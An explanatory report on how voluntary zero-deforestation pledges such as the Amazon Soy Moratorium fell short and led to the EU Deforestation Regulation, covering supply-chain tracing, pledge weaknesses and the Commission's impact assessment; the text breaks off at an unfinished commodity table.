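# From voluntary deforestation pledges to the EU Deforestation Regulation

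## Deforestation, supply chains and the two ways of cleaning them up

The EU Deforestation Regulation (EUDR) bars cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy and wood, and listed products made from them, from the EU market unless they are deforestation-free, legally produced and covered by due diligence. Due diligence means that a company finds out where the goods come from, assesses the risk that they break the rules and reduces that risk before selling them. Goods produced on land cleared of forest after 31 December 2020 are barred. The EU adopted the Regulation in 2023 and has twice postponed the date from which companies must comply, which is now 30 December 2026.

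By then, companies had been voluntarily promising to do roughly the same thing for about seventeen years. These promises are usually called zero-deforestation commitments, or pledges. The best known, the Amazon Soy Moratorium, dates from 2006, and many later ones had a 2020 deadline that companies missed. Pledges and the Regulation both leave protecting the forest itself to others and target the trade in what is produced on the cleared land. How much this can achieve depends on how much of the clearing is for trade.

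### How farming clears forest

People clear forest mostly because the land is worth more to them as pasture or cropland, since there are buyers for what it produces. Some clear land on speculation, before planning any crop.

*Global patterns of commodity-driven deforestation and associated carbon emissions* (Singh and Persson, 2026) provides the broadest recent count, covering 179 countries and 184 commodities. Singh and Persson, of Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, compared satellite records of lost tree cover with maps of crops, pasture and plantations to identify what had replaced the trees. Where no map was good enough to identify the crop, they used farm statistics to divide the loss among crops. They estimated that about 122 million hectares were deforested for farming and tree plantations between 2001 and 2022, or 5.5 million hectares a year, slightly more than the land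 area of Costa Rica. That total is only about a quarter of the tree cover loss that satellites recorded in those years. Much of the rest was due to fire, or to felling and regrowth in forests that people already managed.

Cattle pasture for beef accounts for 40% of the 122 million hectares, tree plantations for 14%, palm oil for 9% and soy for 5%, while cocoa, coffee and rubber together account for less than 5%. The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026) uses the same data to calculate that the Regulation's seven commodities accounted for more than 4 million hectares of deforestation a year between 2015 and 2020, or about 70% of farm-driven deforestation.

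Singh and Persson's totals are less certain than they look. Only 12 to 15% of their deforestation estimate is based on maps of a specific crop. More than half is based partly on statistics, and they advise treating that part as a measure of risk. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts deforestation at 8 to 10 million hectares a year, well above their figure. Their broad finding that pasture accounts for by far the most deforestation, followed by palm oil and soy, does match earlier research.

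Singh and Persson estimate that internationally traded goods accounted for about 30% of the world's agricultural deforestation in 2022, while the rest met demand in the countries where the forest was cleared. Maize, rice and cassava, which the Regulation doesn't cover, account for about 11% of the total, more than twice as much as cocoa, coffee and rubber combined. Persson concludes in AlphaGalileo's *The food commodities driving deforestation globally* that rich countries need to deal with their imports, but that a real reduction also requires action in the producing countries.

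The EU's share of trade-linked deforestation is large but not dominant. *How the EU Deforestation Policy Could Reduce Forest Loss Around the World* (Zantow, 2026) ranks the EU second only to China as an importer of tropical deforestation since 2014, and puts its share of trade-linked forest loss at 16% in 2017. *Extra time for deforestation* (2024), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, gives 15% for 2019 to 2021, and Singh and Persson give about 14% for 2022. Since 30% of farm-driven deforestation enters trade, a 14% share means that EU purchases account for roughly 4% of the world total. That is the approximate ceiling on what an EU import rule can do directly.

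The EU's deforestation footprint also shrank, from roughly 246,000 hectares in 2014 to 92,000 in 2023, according to *EU’s deforestation footprint highlights need for EUDR* by Trase, a group that maps commodity trade. Nearly all of that drop came before the EU adopted the Regulation. Most of it was in palm oil, because Indonesia was clearing much less forest for the crop and the EU was phasing out palm-based biofuel. Trase gives some credit to voluntary efforts and to companies preparing for the law, but doesn't estimate how much either contributed.

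### From a cocoa plot to a chocolate bar

Cocoa from Côte d'Ivoire is now the largest item in that footprint, at about 38,800 hectares a year, or 40% of the EU total, so it is a good example of a supply chain.

The chain starts with a farmer on a small plot. According to Bruegel, five to six million smallholders grow 90% of the world's cocoa. The farmer dries the beans and sells them to a cooperative or a travelling buyer, who mixes them with the neighbours' beans and sells them to a trading company. The trader ships them to Europe, often through a Dutch port such as Rotterdam. An importer there sells them to a manufacturer, quite possibly in Germany. Trase finds that the Netherlands has the largest deforestation footprint in the EU based on where goods arrive, but Germany has the largest after adjusting for re-exports. The manufacturer makes chocolate, which a supermarket sells.

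Each time cocoa beans change hands, information about which plot they came from can be lost, and mixing beans from different plots makes it very hard to recover. Traceability, the ability to follow a product back to the land it came from, therefore has to begin at the farm. Ghana, for example, has built a national system that maps cocoa farms and links each farmer's registration to export records. Both pledges and import laws depend on this information, but they differ in who has to ask for it.

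A voluntary pledge works through a company's purchasing. Suppose a chocolate maker pledges to refuse beans from newly cleared land. It writes that condition into its contract with the trader, who passes it on to the cooperative, which passes it on to the farmer, who then has a reason not to clear land. This can work anywhere in the world without legislation. But a pledge binds only the companies that made it, and they can drop it. A farmer turned down by one buyer can sell to another, so a pledge's effect depends heavily on how many of the available buyers have joined.

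The Regulation applies at the EU border. The main duty falls on the operator, the company that first places the beans on the EU market, which in this example is the importer. The importer has this duty whether or not it, or anyone it sells to, has ever made a pledge. Companies further along, such as the chocolate maker and the supermarket, have a much lighter role, which the European Commission describes as passively collecting and keeping information. Selling to a less scrupulous European buyer therefore doesn't exempt imported goods from the check.

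Exporters can avoid the EU's rules by selling elsewhere. If deforestation-free beans go to the EU and the rest go to other markets, the EU's own record improves while total clearing hardly changes, a pattern known as trade diversion. How easy this is depends heavily on the crop. Bruegel calculates that between 2015 and 2022 the EU took about 41% of the world's net imports of coffee and 35% of its cocoa, but only 14% of its soy. Soy exporters therefore have many more alternatives to Europe than cocoa exporters do. The most successful attempt to change soy farmers' behaviour came from the traders themselves.

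### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

A moratorium is a joint agreement by companies in one industry to stop a practice. The Amazon soy moratorium followed a 2006 report by the campaign group Greenpeace, *Eating the Amazon*, which laid much of the blame for soy-driven clearing on McDonald's. McDonald's in Europe responded by announcing that it would stop buying chicken feed made from Amazon soy, as eFeedLink (2006) reported. British food companies then joined Greenpeace in pressing the soy traders for a deal, according to Greenpeace's *Soya traders agree moratorium on Amazon deforestation following customer pressure* (2006). On 24 July, the trade associations of Brazil's soy processors and grain exporters announced one. Abiove and Anec's *Announcement [Brazil]* (2006) committed their members for two years not to trade soy planted from that October onwards if it grew on Amazon land cleared after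 the day of the announcement. Participants included Cargill, ADM, Bunge, Dreyfus and Amaggi, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *Soy Giants to Boycott Soy From Deforested Land* (2006). The president of the farmers' federation in Mato Grosso, the biggest soy state, called the decision "nefarious".

The traders kept renewing the pause, moved its cut-off date to July 2008 and made it indefinite in 2016. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, report that participating companies bought about 90% of the Amazon's soy, so farmers on newly cleared land had very few buyers. They credit the pact with cutting deforestation by 35%, or about 1.8 million hectares, in the areas at risk from soy during its first ten years. The 35% comes from an earlier study that compared actual clearing with an estimate of clearing without the pact. WWF-Switzerland funded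 the research for the 2026 paper, and WWF's Brazilian branch helped run the moratorium and defended it in court.

As of late 2026 the moratorium has nearly ended. Brazilian law lets a landowner in the Amazon clear up to 20% of a property, but under the moratorium traders refused soy even from land cleared within that limit. Farmers' groups had always objected to this, and Mato Grosso and other soy states eventually passed laws withdrawing tax incentives from companies whose buying rules were stricter than the law. Most of the big traders left early in 2026. Abiove, explaining its withdrawal, said the agreement had "fulfilled its historic role". In August Brazil's Supreme Court found the moratorium constitutional but also upheld the state laws (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*). Brazil's competition authority then closed its cartel investigation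 of the traders (MLex, 2026, *Brazil’s CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling*).

### How the EU makes a law, and when a law starts to bite

The EU's institutions can change the EU Deforestation Regulation, and have done so twice, but Brazil's state governments cannot repeal it.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, can each amend it, and it becomes law only when the two agree on the same wording. Parliament added products to the Deforestation Regulation, and Bruegel points out that such changes make it hard for the Commission to tell foreign governments in advance what a law will require of them. The EU's plan to tackle deforestation goes back to 2019, according to Trase, four years before the law was adopted.

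An EU regulation binds companies in every member state directly, whereas a directive sets a goal that each country must write into its own law. National authorities still carry out the inspections. Parliament and the Council can let the Commission supplement or adjust non-essential parts of a law through delegated acts, which either body can block. In May 2026, for example, the Commission published a draft delegated act that would add soluble coffee and some palm oil derivatives to the product list and remove leather. The Commission couldn't move the starting date this way, so each change required a full amending law, with votes in Parliament and the Council.

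The Deforestation Regulation has two starting dates: the day it entered into force, which made it part of the legal order, and the day it applies, when companies have to obey it. It entered into force on 29 June 2023. At the time of writing it does not yet apply, so for more than three years no importer has had to file anything under it.

However, companies can't wait for the second date. Cocoa that farmers harvest in September may not reach the EU market until the following year, and Bruegel notes that natural rubber from Southeast Asia can take six months to arrive. An importer who wants to sell lawfully in January needs to know about the plot well before then.

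### Timeline, 2006 to 2026

- 24 July 2006: Brazil's soy traders announce a two-year Amazon Soy Moratorium.
- 22 July 2008: The moratorium's later cut-off date; soy from Amazon land cleared after this day is ineligible.
- November 2010: The Consumer Goods Forum, a group of large manufacturers and retailers, pledges zero net deforestation by 2020.
- September 2014: Governments, companies and campaign groups endorse the New York Declaration on Forests, which backs the 2020 goal for farm commodities.
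- 2016: The parties to the Soy Moratorium extend it indefinitely.
- 2019: The European Commission sets out its plan to act against deforestation.
- 31 December 2020: The Regulation's cut-off date.
- November 2021: The Commission proposes the Regulation.
- 31 May 2023: Parliament and the Council adopt it.
- 29 June 2023: The Regulation enters into force, with application due on 30 December 2024.
- December 2024: Parliament and the Council postpone application by a year.
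- December 2025: They postpone it by another year and simplify some of the duties.
- January 2026: Major grain traders withdraw from the Soy Moratorium.
- 4 May 2026: The Commission's review recommends no further change to the basic legal text.
- 12 August 2026: Brazil's Supreme Court upholds both the moratorium's legality and the state laws against it.
- 30 December 2026: The Regulation is due to apply to large and medium-sized companies, with micro and small ones to follow on 30 June 2027.

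## How voluntary pledges worked and why they fell short

By March 2017, 447 companies had made at least 760 public commitments to reduce deforestation in their supply chains, according to *The role of supply-chain initiatives in reducing deforestation* (Lambin, Gibbs and colleagues, 2018). Some companies named a crop, a region and a date after which clearing forest would disqualify a farm, while others promised more sustainable practices without mentioning deforestation. Lambin and colleagues considered most individual company pledges vague.

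### The parts of a pledge

*Criteria for effective zero-deforestation commitments* (Garrett, Levy and colleagues, 2019) sets out eleven criteria for judging whether a pledge was likely to reduce clearing, and applies them to 52 pledges by companies in Forest 500. Forest 500 is a project by the research group Global Canopy that tracks the companies with the most influence over tropical deforestation.

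Some parts of the 2009 cattle agreement were strong, but others had little substance. Several major Brazilian meatpackers, including Minerva, signed it under pressure from campaigners. It covered cattle from the Amazon but not from the Cerrado, the large neighbouring savanna. Most of the other pledges were global on paper, but a company could enforce them only where it had some means of checking compliance.

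The meatpackers promised zero gross deforestation, meaning no clearing at all. About 44% of the pledges that Garrett and colleagues examined had a weaker "net" target, under which new trees in one place can offset forest lost in another. A promise to avoid only illegal clearing is weaker still.

A pledge can also leave out savannas and heavily logged forest if the company counts only land with more than 30% tree canopy as forest. Most pledges relied on a broader test called High Conservation Value, in which experts visit a site to assess its wildlife, ecology and cultural importance, which they can't do by satellite. The meatpackers instead used the Brazilian government's deforestation maps. This protected less but was much easier to check.

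A pledge needs a cut-off date and a target year. Land cleared after the cut-off date is disqualified, and the company must meet its pledge by the target year. The cattle agreement had a 2009 cut-off and took effect immediately. Half of the pledges that dealt only with palm oil had a 2020 target, and 17% had no target year. A distant target year gives landowners time to clear forest before companies have to comply.

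The meatpackers' pledges fell short on tracing cattle. A calf may be born on one ranch, grow up on a second and fatten on a third, but the meatpackers checked only the ranch that sold to them. *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains* (zu Ermgassen, Bastos Lima and colleagues, 2022) reports that Minerva's direct suppliers had bought cattle from a median of 20 other properties. In 2020 Minerva and other meatpackers announced that they would monitor these indirect suppliers too, but two years later it was still unclear how, or which cut-off date they would use.

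Verification was better in Brazil than almost anywhere else because the country has a land registry with the boundaries of rural properties. A buyer can check a ranch's outline against the satellite maps before paying for the cattle. However, landowners draw those boundaries themselves, and officials have not validated most of them. Minerva's outside audits covered only 10% of its Amazon purchases. In other regions, companies mostly relied on certification, in which an auditor confirms that a producer meets a published standard. About 88% of the 52 pledges mentioned certification.

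Finally, suppliers who clear forest anyway have to face a consequence, which under the cattle agreement was losing a buyer. Lambin and colleagues report that slaughterhouses handling a third of the cattle killed in the state of Pará stopped buying from direct suppliers who had cleared land after 2009. But a rancher could avoid this by moving the animals to a clean ranch before the sale, or by selling to a slaughterhouse that hadn't signed.

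### Joint promises, 2010 to 2015

Companies made collective pledges alongside individual ones, and the collective pledges were bigger and looser. In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an association of manufacturers and retailers, promised zero net deforestation by 2020. Its 400 members had combined revenues of more than $2 trillion a year, and the promise covered their purchases of beef, soy, palm oil, timber, pulp and paper, according to *Responding to climate change and the global land crisis*. The Forum's board adopted the goal, but it was voluntary for members. Lambin and colleagues report that by 2016 only 20 to 25% of the members with sustainability commitments had both their own plan with numbers and dates and measures to ensure that their staff or suppliers complied.

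The New York Declaration on Forests followed at a UN climate summit in September 2014. More than 130 governments, companies, campaign groups and indigenous peoples' organisations endorsed it at the start, according to UNFCCC's *UN Climate Summit* (2014), and the number later passed 200. The endorsers promised to do their part to halve the loss of natural forest by 2020 and to try to end it by 2030. They also backed what UNFCCC's *New York Declaration on Forests* (2015) describes as a "private-sector goal" of removing deforestation from farm commodities by 2020.

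Optimism was high at the time. A question-and-answer sheet on the website of the Forest Carbon Partnership Facility, a World Bank-managed fund, described 60% of the world's palm oil trade as having "gone deforestation-free" in nine months, when palm oil companies had only made pledges. In Indonesia, the largest producer, it took until about 2018 for all the companies with pledges to be carrying them out.

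In the Amsterdam Declaration of 2015, several European governments committed to eliminating deforestation from agricultural supply chains, but the declaration didn't require importers to do anything. Industry groups in ten European countries had separately agreed to import only certified palm oil by 2015. This pledge was narrow and measurable, and it got results. Belgium's group reached 100% in 2015 and the Dutch group reached 84%.

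### What happened when 2020 came

The signatories and the people assessing them agreed, mostly before the 2020 deadline, that the signatories would miss their target. Dave MacLennan, then Cargill's chief executive, wrote that the target was unlikely to be met, according to Just Food. Nestlé and Procter & Gamble also admitted that they would fall short. Nestlé still expected to have verified more than 90% of its key farm commodities as deforestation-free by the end of 2020, up from 77% at the start of 2019, according to Business Recorder.

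The Consumer Goods Forum as a whole did worse. In 2019, Global Canopy reported that the Forum would miss its deforestation goal (*Consumer Goods Forum will not achieve deforestation goal*). A year later the Forum conceded that its approach "was not agile enough", according to FoodNavigator's *Food giants launch new deforestation pledge after missing 2020 objectives* (2020), and some of its members started the Forest Positive Coalition of Action. Greenpeace had already accused the Forum's members of having "wasted a decade" (Earthsight, *New York Declaration to halve global forest loss 'impossible' to achieve*). Frances Seymour of the World Resources Institute, an environmental think tank, told Just Food that the Forum was resetting its agenda after a failure, but that the new plan was a step forward and reflected "serious grappling" with the problem.

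*Protecting and Restoring Forests* (September 2019), the independent five-year assessment of the New York Declaration, called the 2020 targets "likely impossible" to meet. The global rate of tree cover loss had risen by 43% since the years before the declaration, and loss of humid tropical primary forest had risen from 3.0 million to 4.3 million hectares a year.

In 2021 the assessors added a note warning that changes in satellite data and methods may have inflated these figures for recent years. Tree cover loss also includes losses from fire and logging unrelated to the signatories' purchases. But even a generous correction would not turn a 43% rise into progress towards halving forest loss. In November 2020 the World Resources Institute reported that by some measures the world was further from ending deforestation than in 2014.

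The same assessors couldn't tell whether companies had kept their pledges or whether the pledges were working, because company reporting was too poor. Only 8% of the companies with commitments had one that covered all of their supply chains and operations. Governments had made international pledges such as the Amsterdam Declaration, but the assessors found concrete regulation only in the timber sector. Their examples were the EU Timber Regulation and the US Lacey Act, both of which covered timber imports before the declaration.

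### Most of the market never signed

Only 21% of the 250 companies in Forest 500 had a zero-deforestation pledge in 2016, although the project had picked them for their influence. Garrett and colleagues also reported that companies with any kind of deforestation policy handled 65% of the world's palm oil in 2017, but only 12% of its pulp and paper and 11% each of its soy and beef. The soy, beef and palm oil figures probably overstate zero-deforestation coverage, since they include weaker policies. Beef, the biggest cause of clearing, was among the commodities with the least coverage.

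Mongabay's *Corporate giants fall short on forest protection commitments* (2025) describes 24 companies that had never made a deforestation commitment in more than ten years of assessments. They include large companies such as WH Group, the world's largest pork producer, and Ashley Furniture Industries.

Low coverage also weakens existing pledges. Mongabay's *To be effective, zero-deforestation pledges need a critical mass, study shows* (2022) covers research on soy in the Amazon and the Cerrado. The researchers found that pledges could reduce local clearing only where both large and small traders adopted and implemented them.

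### Buying through intermediaries

A trader that intends to keep its pledge often doesn't know which farms it buys from. Zu Ermgassen and colleagues combined shipping data, company reports and cattle transport permits for the largest exporters of four commodities to estimate how much each exporter bought through local middlemen.

| Commodity | Share bought through intermediaries, by exporter |
|---|---|
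| Soy, South America | 12–42% |
| Palm oil, Indonesia | 15–90% |
| Live cattle, Brazil | 94–99% |
| Cocoa, Côte d'Ivoire | 100% |

Companies buy crops pooled from many farms for ordinary business reasons. Signing contracts with hundreds of thousands of cocoa farmers would cost far more than buying from cooperatives, and palm fruit spoils within about two days, so nearby mills have to pool it quickly. Buyers of a standard commodity also have little commercial reason to care which farm it came from.

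Many pledges did not cover goods bought through middlemen. COFCO, the fifth-largest soy trader, limited its sourcing policy to direct suppliers. The Brazilian soy trader Amaggi could trace all of its direct purchases to a farm but only 22% of its indirect ones. Deforestation tends to be more common among indirect suppliers. Those selling to slaughterhouses with zero-deforestation pledges were 1.42 times as likely to clear forest as direct suppliers. In Mato Grosso and Pará, one study linked 12% of beef exports to potentially illegal clearing when it counted only direct suppliers, and 48% when it included indirect ones.

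The problem persists in palm oil, the sector with the most pledges. Companies cleared 31,073 hectares of Indonesian forest for oil palm in 2025, slightly more than the year before, according to satellite analysis in Mongabay's *Loopholes undermine palm oil industry's antideforestation pledges* (2026). The campaign group Mighty Earth traced fruit from one plantation group, First Borneo, to other companies' mills up to 350 kilometres away by road. From there the oil could enter the supply chains of traders and brands with pledges. Some of the mills stopped buying from First Borneo after Mighty Earth presented its evidence.

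Ownership can also hide the source. Companies linked to a single Indonesian family, the Fangionos, accounted for about a third of that year's clearing for palm oil. When one of a family's companies loses its customers, another that looks independent on paper can keep selling.

Better maps would help with this only up to a point. Matthew Spencer of the trade initiative IDH pointed out in Reuters Events in 2022 that much of the clearing happens just outside the farms that supply international companies. Criminals or poor smallholders clear the land, and some years later those companies start buying from it.

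Pledges also depend on farmers changing their behaviour, but Trase's *Zero-deforestation commitments failing to reach smallholder farmers in Indonesia's palm oil industry* describes research that found smallholders largely unaware of the commitments. It recommends that companies offer them training and better prices.

### Clearing that moved elsewhere

A pledge can remove deforestation from one company's purchases while clearing continues nearby, a problem researchers call leakage. The cattle agreements are the best-documented case. Ranches that sold directly to participating slaughterhouses cleared less, but Lambin and colleagues cite research showing that by 2014 the agreements had made no difference, on average, to forest cover in the areas around those slaughterhouses in Mato Grosso and Pará. Clearing had shifted to neighbouring properties. Later studies, however, attribute a limited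 reduction in clearing to the agreements.

Clearing can also shift between commodities. A soy farmer in the Amazon could plant soy on old fields, clear new land for cattle, and still comply with the Soy Moratorium. Palm oil pledges have the same gap, since most don't stop a supplier from clearing forest for timber or coconuts. Unilever and Hershey are among the few buyers that look at all of a supplier's operations.

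Evidence that clearing moved between regions is limited, although people often mention it. Lambin and colleagues cite research on the Chaco, a dry forest region shared by Argentina, Paraguay and Bolivia, where large soy and cattle producers tended to buy land for clearing in places with laxer rules. But those were mainly government rules, not voluntary pledges. Garrett and colleagues noted that nobody had yet shown empirically that protecting the Amazon had pushed farming into the savannas, though many people believed it had. Such movement is plausible, but much less certain than the local leakage around slaughterhouses.

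### Companies marking their own work

For most pledges, the public has had only the company's word that the pledge was being kept. The Accountability Framework initiative's *New insights from the AFi and CDP show company progress on deforestation* gives 2025 figures from CDP, a platform where companies report their environmental impact. Of 1,583 companies, 41% had assessed and disclosed how much of what they produced or bought was free of deforestation and other conversion of natural land. Only 17% made comprehensive, high-quality disclosures, and 8% reported that every supply chain they disclosed was at least 90% free of both.

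The number of companies disclosing these shares did rise by 45% in two years, but disclosure is voluntary and the figures are self-reported. Checks inside supply chains are patchy too. Mongabay cites an analysis of 17 major palm oil buyers by the research firm Sustainalytics, which found that 65% didn't regularly audit their suppliers.

More audits might not solve this, since suppliers can hide violations during a visit. Lambin and colleagues thought satellite monitoring might work better, because outsiders can detect forest loss without anyone's permission. They also cited research on voluntary pollution programmes in the United States, which found that without outside oversight, companies with environmental commitments performed no better than companies without them.

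### No penalty for giving up

A supplier who broke a pledge might lose a customer, but a company that dropped its own pledge risked little more than bad publicity. The New York Declaration was explicitly not legally binding, and the traders who left the Soy Moratorium in early 2026 were free to do so.

Companies have used that freedom. Mongabay's *EUDR is starting to steer company actions despite slow progress* (2026) reports that Forest 500 accused 14 companies of backtracking in 2025 by removing commitments or leaving certification schemes. One was Minerva, which had changed the wording of its CDP report to cover only illegal deforestation. Minerva denied backtracking and said it stood by its 2021 goal of removing illegal deforestation from its supply chain by 2030. For the Amazon, that goal is weaker than the cattle agreement, which also ruled out legal clearing.

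Bad publicity can sometimes push palm oil traders to suspend suppliers that clear forest. Mighty Earth sends satellite alerts about deforestation to more than two dozen of the largest palm oil companies, then presses traders to suspend the suppliers responsible. Traders have sometimes done so within 48 hours. Phil Aikman, who runs the campaign, told Mongabay that there had been "an awful lot of suspensions" over ten years. But this pressure depends on a campaign group having the money and good satellite images to keep watching, and it works best on companies with brands to protect.

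### Where pledges did better

The Soy Moratorium is still the best argument for voluntary action. In most Amazon municipalities where farmers grew soy, participating traders covered up to 100% of the market, and anyone could check the results against public satellite data. The usual estimate is that the moratorium saved 1.8 million hectares of forest in ten years, plus or minus 900,000, which is a large area even at the low end.

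The moratorium had government help, however. Between 2004 and 2015 Brazil increased fines, set up its property registry and restricted credit for landowners who cleared forest illegally, so it's difficult to separate the traders' contribution from the state's. The moratorium also had gaps, since only 45% of traders wrote the cut-off date and other moratorium terms into their contracts for soy bought indirectly.

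A less famous pledge succeeded in Chile's timber industry. After campaigners put pressure on retailers, the three largest forestry companies agreed to stop clearing native forest for plantations. Deforestation on their land then fell significantly compared with other forestry properties. Because the companies controlled the land themselves, they did not have to trace suppliers.

The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI 2022) reported that Indonesian palm oil exporters with pledges had 70% of their competitors' deforestation risk per tonne, though its comparison couldn't show whether the pledges had caused the difference. Robert Heilmayr of the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the finding "the first clear evidence" of a link between pledges and lower risk, and for a while palm oil looked like another success.

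In *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance but no additionality*, Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026) tested whether clearing had fallen further on concessions whose mill owners had pledges. Concessions are the areas where companies have permission to grow oil palm. The researchers used satellite records of clearing, linked concessions to mills and mills to their owners, and compared 328 concessions whose mill owners had pledges with 164 whose mill owners did not.

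| Mill owner | Clearing per year, 2001–2012 | Clearing per year, 2018–2020 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pledge | 7.10% | 0.48% | −6.63 |
| Without a pledge | 7.12% | 0.62% | −6.50 |

Companies with pledges had largely kept them, but clearing had collapsed almost as much among companies without pledges. The remaining difference of about 0.12 points is statistically indistinguishable from zero. "This implies that these companies aren't unique," Heilmayr said in Tasoff's *Declines in deforestation aren't driven by corporate sustainability pledges* (2026).

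Stigler and colleagues suggest several reasons for the general decline. By 2012 forest covered only about a tenth of the average concession, so little was left to clear. Palm oil prices were low between 2018 and 2020. The Indonesian government had also restricted new concessions and banned clearing on deep peat, although critics doubt how well it enforced either measure.

The result is weaker evidence against pledges than it may seem. The margin of error is more than a percentage point in either direction, which is larger than the remaining rate of clearing. Companies without pledges may also have held back because they didn't want to lose future customers. If so, the pledges helped to protect forest in both groups, and comparing the groups misses that effect. When the researchers grouped concessions by who bought the oil instead of who owned the mill, they again found no significant effect,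 but that comparison is less reliable because clearing in the two groups had followed different trends before the pledges.

Stigler and colleagues don't recommend that companies abandon their commitments. They think pledges could matter more when prices rise or governments relax their rules, as happened in Brazil around 2015, but nobody has been able to test this in Indonesia yet. They also expect most palm oil from these concessions to satisfy the EU's deforestation-free rule, because companies had cleared the land long before the end of 2020.

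## How the law reached the EU agenda and was adopted, 2019–2023

The European Commission was already preparing a law when the pledges' 2020 deadline passed. Its first commitment, in a July 2019 policy paper on the world's forests, had been much weaker. It undertook only to "assess additional demand side regulatory and non-regulatory measures", according to the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). Demand-side measures target the buyers of farm goods instead of the farmers. The result could still have been a label or an information campaign.

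### From a study to a promised law

In 2018, the European Parliament and several governments, including those of France and Germany, asked for EU legislation. Two days before the European elections of May 2019, environmental groups launched a joint campaign for a law, according to Stevens's *Lobbying across policy stages* (2023). The Greens gained seats in those elections, and the incoming Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen, had campaigned on a European Green Deal, a broad climate and environment programme. In September, Frans Timmermans, her choice to run it, promised to respond to the calls for a law.

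In December 2019 EU governments agreed that existing policies were not enough to halt deforestation and backed the Commission's plan to assess new ones. In May 2020 the Commission announced in its biodiversity and food strategies that it would propose a law in 2021, and that October it added the proposal to its work programme.

On 22 October 2020, Parliament formally asked the Commission to propose a law. A treaty article allows such requests and requires the Commission to give reasons if it refuses. Since the Commission had already promised a proposal, the request mattered mainly for its content. Parliament wanted mandatory due diligence, a cut-off date no later than 2015, and protection for other ecosystems as well as forests. It also opposed relying on voluntary labels, because they leave it to shoppers to avoid deforestation.

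### The 1.2 million responses

The European Commission's public consultation ran from 3 September to 10 December 2020 and drew 1,194,761 responses, the second-highest number in the EU's history. In its impact assessment for the law, *Minimising the risk of deforestation and forest degradation* (2021), the Commission attributed 1,193,611 of them to one campaign, #Together4Forests. The campaign, backed by more than 200 organisations, gave supporters a questionnaire with the answers already filled in.

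The Commission analysed the remaining 1,150 responses separately, as its own guidelines required. Of these respondents, 88% wanted an EU definition of "deforestation-free", not just a check that goods were legal where they were produced. About 69% considered mandatory due diligence suitable, and 57% considered voluntary due diligence unsuitable. The respondents were people and organisations who chose to take part, so these percentages do not represent the EU public.

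In its questions and answers on the proposal, the European Commission cited the 1.2 million responses and "overwhelming support from European citizens". Getting more than a million people to submit a form shows political strength, but the campaigners had written the answers. A YouGov poll they publicised, in which 87% of respondents supported new laws, is better evidence of public opinion.

### Seventeen measures and five finalists

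In an impact assessment, the European Commission compares ways of dealing with a problem before it proposes a law. For this law, it started with 17 measures and eliminated 11 early, including voluntary labelling, voluntary due diligence and private certification. It dropped the voluntary measures on the grounds that some companies had been using them for years "with little success".

The Commission's case against voluntary due diligence was mostly about free-riding. In one survey of 500 influential companies and financial institutions, about 43% had no deforestation commitment, so companies that paid to remove deforestation from their supply chains had to compete with companies that didn't. The advantage of joining a voluntary scheme also shrinks as more competitors join, which tempts members to cut corners. The Commission cited a review of more than 150 voluntary schemes in which over 80%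 performed poorly on at least one indicator. This figure includes any scheme that did poorly on a single indicator, even if it did well on all the others, so it is limited evidence that the schemes performed poorly overall.

Voluntary labels depend on companies using them and shoppers noticing them. Some evidence suggested that they could work. In experiments in the United States, a Fair Trade label raised sales of two popular coffees by almost 10%. But the Commission doubted that enough companies would sign up, and thought another label might further confuse shoppers who already see too many.

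Private certification had more supporters, especially among businesses, which wanted a certificate to count as proof of compliance. The Commission objected that standards and audits varied too much, and that a dishonest company could sell more "certified" timber than it had bought. It decided that companies could use certificates as evidence but would remain legally responsible for their own checks.

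All five remaining options would ban goods from newly cleared land and goods produced illegally. They differed in how companies and governments would enforce the ban. The table gives the Commission's scores, with more plus signs for a better result.

| Option | How it would work | Curbing EU-driven deforestation | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mandatory due diligence by companies | ++ | ++ |
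| 2 | The same, with countries sorted by risk and a public list of offenders | ++++ | ++++ |
| 3 | Due diligence, helped by mandatory public certification in producing countries | +++ | +++ |
| 4 | Due diligence and a mandatory label | ++ | + |
| 5 | Certificates from producing countries, with warnings and possible import bans for countries that fail | + | + |

The Commission chose the second option. Sorting countries by risk, which it calls benchmarking, would let inspectors focus on the riskiest places and reduce companies' work elsewhere. It would also give governments a reason to protect their forests, since exporters in low-risk countries would have easier access to the EU. The third option offered a similar incentive, but only if producing countries agreed to set up certification systems. A mandatory label would add little if the law already kept banned goods out of shops.

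The fifth option copied the EU's rules against illegal fishing and was the only one without due diligence. EU companies would have had no direct costs, but an import ban could have cut them off from a major supplier, since a few countries supply most of the EU's palm oil and cocoa. The option's low scores are hard to interpret because the Commission could assess it only in qualitative terms and admitted that it lacked precise figures on how well the fishing rules worked.

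Due diligence was the expected choice. An earlier EU feasibility study had rated it the most effective tool, as the legal scholar Partiti noted in *Private Processes and Public Values* (2021). Partiti also thought companies were unlikely to fully implement public goals unless they faced possible liability.

### Why legal clearing counts too

The EU Timber Regulation banned only illegally harvested wood. The Commission considered extending that approach to farm goods and rejected it. The research group Forest Trends estimated that about 69% of tropical forest clearing for commercial farming between 2013 and 2019 was illegal, so a legality test would have missed roughly a third of this clearing. It could also have rewarded governments for weakening their forest laws, because more of their exports would then have qualified.

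Deforestation was also easier to check than legality. An importer checking legality has to make sense of foreign permits and land records, sometimes from countries with serious corruption, but it can check for deforestation by comparing a farm's location, if known, with satellite images. The Commission therefore wanted a definition of forest that could be measured by satellite. It adapted the one used by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization: more than half a hectare of land with trees over five metres tall and canopy cover of more than 10%. It rejected more refined systems that grade forests by ecological value, partly because many of them require site visits.

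### Choosing the goods and the date

The Commission started with eight commodities and kept six: cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, soy and wood. For each of the original eight except wood, it divided the value of EU imports by the deforestation linked to EU consumption. A high ratio meant the law would burden a lot of trade for each hectare of forest it could protect.

| Commodity | Deforestation linked to EU consumption (hectares a year) | EU imports (€ million a year) | Imports per hectare (€ million) |
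|---|---|---|---|
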